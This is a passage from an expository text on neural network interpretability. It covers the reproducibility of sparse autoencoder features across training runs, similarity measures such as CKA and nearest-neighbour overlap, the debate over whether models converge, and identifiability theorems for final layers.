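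Finding a unique set of features also wouldn't show that the network uses them. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out that the SAE's objective depends only on one layer's activations, not on the operations that produce or use them. In the toy network whose next layer gives redness a weight of zero, an SAE would still find a latent for red.

### Training the same SAE twice

We can test a real SAE by training it again from a different random seed, which changes its starting weights, since we have no list of true features to check it against. If the two dictionaries disagree, at most one of them can be correct.

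Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order. They matched the latents of each pair one-to-one, once by the similarity of their encoder vectors and once by the similarity of their decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000.

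A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so even a shared latent can point in a noticeably different direction. A cosine this high is still far above chance, because random directions in a layer with hundreds of units are nearly at right angles.

Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single SAE probably misses some interpretable features. They also found that agreement between SAEs fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

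### Which latents come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs, but about half the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of them, and a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

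They then removed latents from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because the unstable ones were active less than half as often. Even so, removing unstable latents only slightly changed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions, while removing stable ones damaged both much more. Explanations of the unstable latents often described fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. However, as with deleting single units, an average over all text could hide a large effect on rare inputs.

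The unstable latents had more in common across runs than their individual directions suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one SAE accounted for the unstable latents in another almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. So the runs found roughly the same subspace but divided it differently. This subspace locates the latents only coarsely, because its effective dimension was about 60% of the stream's.

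The type of SAE also matters:

| SAE type | Latents active | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set the latent to zero below it. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones. With about 60 active latents, ReLU SAEs reconstruct less accurately. They can nearly match the reconstruction of the sparser TopK SAE and remain more stable, but only with almost three times as many active latents. More training helped only up to a point, with the unstable share levelling off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens in the main TopK setting.

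### Why the published percentages differ

The 75% for GPT-2 and the 30% for Llama aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that GPT-2's features are more definite. The Llama SAEs had eight times as many latents, and larger dictionaries agree less even on the same model. They were also trained on an MLP layer rather than the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose required both encoders and decoders to agree, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoders. The use of one-to-one matching matters little, because both studies found that it gives nearly the same results as taking each latent's closest counterpart.

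Other studies report averages instead of the share of latents that agree. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a mean correlation of 0.80 between dictionaries with TopK SAEs on language-model activations, and argue that good design choices can make SAEs consistent. As with units, an average doesn't show how many latents agree. With a mean of 0.80, the fraction above a threshold of 0.7 could be 75% or 100%. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives a fuller picture by reporting the average similarity, the fraction of latents above 0.7, and the fraction that also pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter test.

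None of these measures shows that two matched latents do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether editing either one has the same effect on the model's output. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Larger dictionaries contain different features

Even with a perfectly stable SAE, the researcher would still have to choose the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (its features can't be split into smaller ones).

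To test completeness, they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call SAE stitching. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. If adding a latent from a larger SAE reduced a smaller one's reconstruction error, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error grew, the latent overlapped with similar ones already in the smaller SAE and had to replace them instead. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 such latents relative to the one with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

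"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an SAE's latents can be broken down into simpler ones. It trains a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE approximates each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E, among others. When given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many latents are therefore partly composed of simpler ones, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

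Leask and colleagues attribute such combinations to the sparsity penalty, and the original toy network illustrates why. If an SAE represents a red ball, (1, 1), with separate latents for red and round, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If it uses a single "red ball" latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71), the penalty is only 1.41. An SAE with a spare latent will therefore tend to use it for red balls, although the network has only two units, one for each property. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE could learn six latents, one for each property, and a large one could learn nine, one for each combination. Hillar and Sommer's theorem can't be used to choose between these dictionaries, because it takes the number of features as given.

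### Dividing up a circle of weekdays

Some features need more than one dimension, and for these features, many dictionaries of the same size can be equally good. For example, language models represent the days of the week roughly as a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane, centred on zero. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to reconstruct all seven days. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, with at most two active for any one day.

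Rotating all three directions by 60 degrees gives a new dictionary that reconstructs every day just as exactly. But no direction in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs share no latents, even though their latents span the same plane. A third SAE might use seven latents, one for each day. The data determine the plane in all three cases, but not which directions inside it the SAE uses. Three directions in one plane violate the spark condition when two can be active at once, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply.

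*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as one reason why dictionaries change between runs. Manifolds are curved shapes such as circles, and Bhalla and colleagues found them in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, colours, temperatures and years. When they gradually moved an activation vector from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the model also responds to the points in between.

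Bhalla and colleagues then tested five kinds of SAE on the same layer. An SAE could capture a manifold with a small fixed group of latents that spans it, or tile it with latents that each cover one part. The SAEs mixed the two, using many more latents than the manifold's dimension required. In the case of calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others encoded the decade. Grouping latents by how often they were active together recovered the manifolds better than grouping them by the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should interpret groups of latents, not only single ones.

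Gerasimov and colleagues tested the same explanation with artificial data. They built activation vectors in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which had directions in a shared plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared plane can produce unstable latents, though the researchers acknowledge that some unstable latents in real models may have other causes.

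### Random baselines

An SAE could pass the usual tests of quality without finding a network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-entry activation vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active in each vector. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems likely in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the three other types of SAE recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

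In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were almost equally stable on GPT-2. A definite dictionary requires stability, but similar stability doesn't imply similar success at finding the true features, because an SAE can learn the same wrong features every time it is trained.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with SAEs that had random parts. In one version, each latent's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored close to the fully trained SAEs on how well a language model could describe its latents (0.87 against 0.90), how well single latents detected given concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

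The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. A cosine of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so these latents could learn a good deal. When the directions were frozen, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained one, and was worse at editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs.

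Another check is to train SAEs on networks with random weights. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that SAEs trained on such transformers can still produce latents with plausible descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this with a random GPT-2 and also measured stability across seeds. The descriptions again scored well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. So comparing seeds can reveal a failure that is not visible in interpretability scores.

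Average scores can also hide problems with the latents that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents contributing most to the total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. If we use an SAE to explain a model's behaviour, many of the explanations will include those latents.

### Is there a complete list to find?

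Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and then use the list to check that the model is safe, for example that it will never lie. This plan depends on a strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network represents consists of simple features, each with its own direction. There is good evidence for the much weaker claim that many properties have directions.

One objection is that there may be more than one way to divide the world into simple concepts, as the dispute over cells for tulips and toast showed. Zhang and Wang call this the granularity problem. An SAE with too few latents has to merge or omit concepts, and one with too many has duplicate or unused latents. But the right number depends on which set of concepts we want to explain. An SAE with enough latents could memorise every input, which would give a complete list without explaining anything.

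A network may also use variables that don't describe the input, such as how many times it has repeated a step. Such a variable could have a direction, but we would need to understand the calculation to know what the variable meant. Other knowledge may have no direction. A calculator gives the same answer for 3 × 7 and 7 × 3, but no part of it stores the rule that order doesn't matter. The rule follows from how the whole device works, and a network could follow a rule in the same way.

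None of this proves that networks lack a complete list of features. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, but if such units don't exist, training better autoencoders won't find them.

### Making the dictionary definite, or doing without

Several methods make dictionaries more reproducible, including two that Gerasimov and colleagues describe. Archetypal SAEs (Fel and colleagues, 2025) tie each direction to typical examples in the data. Ordered SAEs (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) train the first few latents to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then a longer list, and so on, which gives each latent a definite place in the order.

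Gerasimov and colleagues' own method pools latents from several SAEs, removes near-duplicates and keeps the ones that reappear most often. After brief further training, the pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so stability improved with little loss in reconstruction. The method requires training several SAEs first, and Barez and colleagues note that combining runs takes extra computation.

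Pooling several training runs can make a dictionary definite by recovering real features that some runs missed by chance. A fixed rule for choosing directions may make it definite only by convention. For example, if the network represents the weekdays as a circle, a rule could always pick the same three directions to describe it. Everyone who follows the rule will get the same latents, but nothing in the network distinguishes those three directions from any other three.

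Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activation space, rather than the only correct one. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This works for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour and can check that a latent does so. But the lack of a latent for deception doesn't show that the model has no such feature, because an SAE with a different seed or a larger dictionary might contain one.

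## What do similarity scores between two networks measure?

An SAE's latents depend on its random seed, size and type, so a comparison of two networks' latents does too. Similarity scores avoid this by comparing whole layers. Each score is a single number that measures how similarly two layers respond to the same inputs, and computing it doesn't require matching their units or features first.

### Five ways to score a pair of layers

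Suppose xᵢ and yᵢ are two networks' activation vectors for input i, after we subtract each network's average vector. Five scores come up repeatedly in the research:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, makes a table for each network showing how similar its vectors are for every pair of inputs, for example by their dot products or distances. The score is the correlation between the two tables.
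- Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) also uses tables of dot products, Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ and Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ·yⱼ. The score is their cosine similarity, ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² ΣLᵢⱼ²).
- Linear regression finds the matrix W for which Wxᵢ best predicts yᵢ. The score, R², is the share of the variance in the second network's vectors that the prediction accounts for.
- Procrustes distance scales both sets of vectors to the same total size, then rotates or reflects one set to bring it as close as possible to the other. The score is the distance that remains.
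- Nearest-neighbour overlap finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each network. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common.

The table shows which changes to one of the layers leave each score the same, with unit matching for comparison:

| Score | Reordering units | Rotation | Rescaling units separately | Any invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit matching | Yes | No | Yes, if positive | No |
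| RSA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Regression, predicting layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression, predicted layer | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All of these scores stay the same when a whole layer is multiplied by one positive number. Nearest-neighbour overlap also stays the same when the distances between inputs are distorted, as long as each input keeps the same neighbours.

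Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, argue that a score should ignore exactly those changes under which we count two representations as equivalent. Researchers disagree about which changes those are. Some would ignore multiplication by any invertible matrix, because a linear layer that follows can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues (2019), who introduced CKA, objected that training itself is sensitive to such changes. They added that when a layer has more units than there are inputs, an invertible matrix can turn almost any set of activation vectors into any other. In that case, a score that ignored all invertible matrices would rate nearly every pair of networks as identical.

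### Why a high score doesn't locate a feature

Rotating a layer can leave it without a unit for red, but doesn't change any of the five scores. So none of them can show that a unit for red exists, let alone which unit it is.

For example, suppose the toy network's inputs are red bricks, red balls, white bricks and white balls in equal numbers. Linear CKA between the original network and copy 2 is 1, although no unit in copy 2 stands for red. It is only 0.93 between the original and copy 1, which has a unit for each feature but at different scales. Unit matching gives the opposite ranking, with 1 for copy 1 and 0.71 for copy 2.

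A high score doesn't guarantee that a particular feature has a direction in both networks. Suppose one network has two units with activations 10 × red and 1 × round, and another has two units with activations 10 × red and 1 × large, where the three properties are independent and equally common. Linear CKA is above 0.999, yet the second network has no information about roundness. The score is this high because a feature's weight in the sums used to compute CKA grows with the fourth power of its scale, so red counts 10,000 times as much as round. In transformers, the outlier coordinates of the residual stream could dominate a score in the same way.

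### How superposition lowers the scores

Low scores can mislead too. Liu and colleagues worked out what RSA and linear CKA measure when two networks hold the same features in superposition. Suppose both networks represent the same n features z, one as x = Az and the other as y = Bz. For inputs i and j, the dot product of the first network's vectors is

xᵢ·xⱼ = (Azᵢ)·(Azⱼ) = zᵢᵀGzⱼ, where G = AᵀA

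G is the Gram matrix of the encoding, and its entry Gₚᵣ is the dot product of the directions for features p and r. The second network has a Gram matrix H = BᵀB.

To compare the two tables of dot products, we multiply matching entries and average over pairs of inputs. Liu and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of (zᵢᵀGzⱼ)(zᵢᵀHzⱼ) is then ΣGₚᵣHₚᵣ, because every other term averages to zero. With many inputs, RSA and linear CKA therefore both approach

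ΣGₚᵣHₚᵣ / √(ΣGₚᵣ² ΣHₚᵣ²)

This score is the cosine similarity of the two networks' Gram matrices. It depends on how each network arranges the features' directions, even though both represent exactly the same features.

For example, networks A and B store the same four features in opposite pairs but have no pair in common. Each Gram matrix has four entries of 1 on the diagonal and four entries of −1 for the opposite pairs, so its squared entries add up to 8. The −1s are in different places in the two matrices, so only the diagonal contributes to ΣGₚᵣHₚᵣ, which is 4. Linear CKA is therefore 4/8 = 0.5. R² is also 0.5 when one feature is active at a time, even though both networks then hold the same information.

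Larger networks can score much lower. Suppose the entries of A and B are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each layer has m units. The n diagonal entries of each Gram matrix are then all about m. The other entries, roughly n² of them, have random signs and an average square of m. When we multiply the matrices entry by entry, the diagonals contribute about nm² and the rest mostly cancels out. But the squared entries of a single matrix add up to about nm² + n²m. The expected score is therefore about

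nm² / (nm² + n²m) = m/(m + n)

which is close to m/n when m is much smaller than n. For regression, the expected R² is m/n for any m up to n, because the m units of the first layer can reproduce only that share of a random encoding.

In simulations with 1,000 features, Liu and colleagues found that the formulas matched the results closely. If at most 8 of the 1,000 features are active at a time, about 39 units are enough to recover them, according to the compressed-sensing estimate k ln(n/k), ignoring a constant factor. Two random encodings of that width would have an expected CKA of only 0.04. Using five times as many units would raise it only to 0.16.

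These scores are low because the two networks arrange their features differently, which can happen even without superposition. If both networks used the same arrangement, CKA would be 1 however many features shared each unit. When m equals n, there is no superposition, but two random encodings still score about 0.5 because their directions overlap in different ways. Networks trained on similar data probably don't arrange their features independently. For example, features that rarely occur together tend to end up in opposite directions, which would make the Gram matrices more alike. The m/n result is therefore better treated as a warning about what can happen than as a prediction for real models.

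### Sharing fewer features and scoring higher

This effect can also make similarity scores rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs in which each network had 1,000 features and shared between 700 and 1,000 of them with the other. Some pairs that shared fewer features scored higher on linear CKA than pairs that shared all 1,000, because their layers were wider.

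For random encodings, we can estimate the CKA score by multiplying the fraction of features shared by √(m₁/(m₁ + n)) and √(m₂/(m₂ + n)), where m₁ and m₂ are the layers' widths and n is the number of features each layer encodes. Layers of 450 and 150 units that share all 1,000 features should score about 0.20. Two layers of 450 units that share only 700 of their 1,000 features should score about 0.22. Someone ranking the pairs by CKA would wrongly conclude that the second pair shares more features.

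Model size can make similarity scores misleading. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may look more alike partly because they compress their features less.

### Decoding the features before comparing them

If the arrangement of the features lowers the scores, recovering the features first should raise them. In the simulations, Liu and colleagues trained SAEs separately on each network's activation vectors, without access to the true features. R² was much higher between the recovered latents than between the raw vectors, and it came close to the result for autoencoders trained on the true features, provided the layers had enough units to make recovery possible.

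Liu and colleagues then tried this on 630 pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP, two kinds of image model. For most pairs, one layer's latents predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did. But the SAEs had been trained jointly to reconstruct both layers from each layer's latents, so the latents were trained to do what the test measured. They would probably beat plain linear regression even if the models had no superposition, so this result is weaker evidence than the simulations.

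*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* avoids this problem by training a separate SAE for each network. It compares pairs of image classifiers that started from different random weights. In a vision transformer, matching SAE latents instead of units raised the soft-matching score in both layers tested. In ResNet50, it raised the score in a late layer but lowered it in a middle one. In toy models with 64 features, matching latents raised the score for networks with 16 or 32 units but lowered it for those with 8, possibly because the two 8-unit networks represented few of the same features.

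With regression, SAE latents from one network generally predicted the other network's units better than raw units did, but predicting latents from latents usually worked worse, perhaps because it combines the errors of two SAEs. Latents also predicted activity in people's visual cortex better than units did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. The researchers acknowledge that an SAE might be building new representations instead of separating existing ones.

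### Do models converge as they grow?

The best-known claim based on similarity scores is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if they were trained on different data and for different purposes. Huh and colleagues gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared which items were near each other in each model. The more capable language models matched the vision models more closely.

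Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models can score higher even if they have nothing in common. One is that in a wide layer, the vectors for different inputs tend to be nearly at right angles, so each input is similar mainly to itself. The two networks' tables of dot products then look alike even if we shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images. Linear CKA's chance level is roughly the layers' effective dimension (the number of directions over which their activations spread) divided by the number of inputs. With an effective dimension of 100 and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.1. The chance level for sharing 10 nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs is about 0.01 and doesn't depend on width.

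The other reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the more pairs there are, the higher the best score will be by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They repeatedly scrambled which caption went with which image and recalculated the highest score over all layer pairs. The threshold τ was the score that shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time. A score s then became

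calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

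### The trouble with calibrating a maximum

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself could have removed the CKA trend. CKA's chance level varies from layer to layer because some layers have a higher effective dimension. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the models really agree.

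For example, suppose the highest CKA between a vision model and a small language model is 0.50, and the highest shuffled score is 0.20. The calibrated score is 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38. With a larger language model, suppose the highest CKA rises to 0.55 and the highest shuffled score rises to 0.35. The calibrated score falls to 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31. But if the layers with the highest CKA had a threshold of 0.10 in both cases, the score calibrated at those layers would rise from 0.44 to 0.50.

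Shi and colleagues measured how the highest CKA over all layers changed with model size in four families of language models. The numbers are rank correlations between size and score, averaged over vision models:

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, reversed or weakened in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either in the middle or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. The trends also held for a corrected version of CKA, whose chance level is zero in every layer. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

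Their own evidence is limited. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically convincing trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to their prediction. Data preparation can have an even larger effect. Like Huh and colleagues, they normally clipped extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the middle-layer trends for BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap. So although the neighbourhood trend survived calibration, it can still depend on how the data are prepared.

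The same problem affects claims about which layers of two models correspond. If someone picks the pair of layers with the highest CKA, they may be picking layers with a high chance level.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and uses numerical similarities, while nearest-neighbour overlap covers only nearby inputs and ignores how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tried to separate these two differences.

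One global score that ignores distances is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the shortest total length. Across the 204 pairs of models, this share generally rose with model size, even after calibration, and it correlated closely with nearest-neighbour overlap (rank correlation 0.968).

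You et al. then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more the models disagreed about its length. When a 10% difference in length reduced the weight to 39%, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. Any stricter rule would lower the scores, but they also rose less with model size, which is more informative. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

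The local half of this conclusion has better support than the global half. Shi and colleagues note that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, these links made up about 88% of those that two models' trees shared, so comparing the trees again mostly measured nearest-neighbour agreement. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but the tests did not establish a trend with size.

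Shi and colleagues tested whether the vision and language models put all the distances between inputs in the same order and only stretched them differently. They looked for an increasing function that would turn one model's squared distances into the other's. The best such function explained almost none of the disagreement that remained after a straight-line fit, so the models differed in which inputs were further apart.

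Agreement about neighbours also depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that it collapses on large datasets if k stays the same, and Shi and colleagues, who discuss that study, saw this too. With k = 10, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The ten nearest of 16,384 images are much more alike than the ten nearest of 256, so agreeing on them requires finer distinctions. Relative to chance, the overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. When k grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed roughly stable. These models seem to agree much more about broad groups of similar images than about the closest matches within a group.

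### What convergence would mean for a feature's location

If two networks had a linear CKA of exactly 1, a rotation and a single change of scale would turn one network's centred activation vectors into the other's. Each feature direction in one network would have a counterpart in the other, and the angles between directions would be the same. Someone could apply the rotation to a probe from one network and use it on the other. But the features could still be in different units, as they are in the original toy network and copy 2.

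If a linear map W predicts the second network's activations y from the first network's activations x with an R² of 1, then y = Wx, and reading y along a direction w gives the same result as reading x along Wᵀw. Any feature with a reading direction in the second network therefore has one in the first, but a feature with a reading direction in the first might not have one in the second. The angles between directions could also differ between the two networks.

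Two networks can give every input the same nearest neighbours even if their directions don't match. Suppose networks A and B receive many inputs, each with one of the four features active at a value between 0.5 and 1. In both networks, inputs with the same active feature are at most 0.5 apart, and inputs with different ones are at least 0.7 apart. Each input therefore has the same k nearest neighbours in both networks, as long as k is smaller than the number of inputs per feature. Nearest-neighbour overlap is 1, but linear CKA is still 0.5 and no linear map turns one network's vectors into the other's.

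In that case, we can still recognise z₁'s location in each network as the region where inputs with z₁ active cluster together. We could find this region in network B by running such inputs through the network. But we couldn't work out z₁'s direction in network B from its direction in network A and a list of shared neighbours. If the Aristotelian hypothesis is right and the Platonic one is wrong, we should expect large models to share this kind of location. At an overlap of 0.0085, even the neighbourhoods match only loosely.

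## If two networks give the same outputs, must their representations match?

A similarity score measures how alike two networks are, but not whether they had to be alike. Training might equally well have produced two networks with the same outputs and very different hidden layers. Identifiability theory studies how far the data and the training objective determine a network's representations. They cannot distinguish between representations related by a symmetry. An identifiability theorem proves that, under certain conditions, these symmetries are the only ambiguity. The uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries is one example.

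### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with the world

Suppose we train a network twice, and a given layer's activation vector for input x is f(x) in one run and f′(x) in the other. The layer is identifiable up to a class of maps if, whenever both runs reach the lowest possible loss, some map h in the class gives f(x) = h(f′(x)) for every input. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this to near-identifiability, which allows f(x) and h(f′(x)) to differ by up to a distance ε.

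As in the toy network, a feature's location is more definite when the class of transformations is smaller. The main classes here are invertible matrices, rigid motions (rotations, reflections and shifts) and signed permutations, which reorder units and can flip their signs.

Nelson and colleagues call this kind of agreement between runs statistical identifiability. Structural identifiability requires every run to recover the factors that generated the data, such as the position and size of the object in a picture, up to the same class of maps. Two runs that both match the true factors must also match each other, but two runs can match each other without matching the true factors. For example, if we fit a straight line to y = x² for x between 0 and 1, with enough evenly spread data, we get y = x − 1/6 every time. The fitted line has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the slope of the true curve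 rises from 0 to 2.

### Why equal outputs fix the last layer

Language models and many image classifiers turn their last hidden layer into probabilities in the same way. The layer has an activation vector f(x), each possible label y has its own vector g(y), and

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all labels y′. In a language model, the labels are the tokens that could come next. Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input and label, an invertible matrix relates their last layers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give a version of the theorem. Suppose both layers have d units. The proof takes four steps:

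1. Pick a reference label y₀ and take the logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y₀|x). The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. The models agree on every probability, so f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).
3. Pick d other labels. Make the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the second model to get L′. The d equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
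4. If L is invertible, f(x) = Mf′(x), where M = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix M is the same for every input. It must also be invertible if the vectors f(x) span all d dimensions, because a matrix without an inverse would confine them to a smaller subspace.

The proof therefore needs a diversity condition, which is that the activation vectors and the differences between label vectors each span the whole layer. For the label differences to span a layer of d units, there must be at least d + 1 labels. GPT-2 has enough labels, with about 50,000 tokens and layers on the order of a thousand units, but a classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last layer does not.

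With too few labels, two networks can give the same outputs but represent different features. Suppose the toy network uses its score, 3 × red + 2 × round, to choose between two labels. There is only one log ratio, so equal outputs fix only that combination of redness and roundness. A second network could give the same outputs with the whole score in its first unit and the object's size in its second, which doesn't affect the output. If there are three labels instead, and the two log ratios are 3 × red and 2 × round, any two-unit network with the same outputs must represent both redness and roundness.

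When the condition holds, every linear probe for one last layer has an exact counterpart in the other, because M is invertible. But the outputs don't determine the axes, because the label vectors can compensate for any invertible linear change to f(x), as the next layer's weights could in the toy network. Two networks with equal outputs can therefore differ in whether red has its own unit and in the angle between the directions for red and round.

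The theorem doesn't depend on how the networks compute f(x), so it can apply to two different architectures as long as their last layers have the same number of units.

### Nearly equal outputs can hide different layers

Separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Researchers usually measure the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over inputs of Σ p(y|x) log(p(y|x)/p′(y|x)), which is zero only when the two models agree. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have a KL divergence as close to zero as we like while their last layers remain far from linearly related.

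Networks A and B, which store four features in different opposite pairs, show how this happens. Suppose the four features are now four labels, and exactly one is right for each input. Each label's vector g(y) points in the same direction as the activation vector for that label, and has length ρ. When label 1 is right, the four logits (the dot products f(x)·g(y)) are:

| Network | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 |
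|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ρ | −ρ | 0 | 0 |
| B | ρ | 0 | −ρ | 0 |

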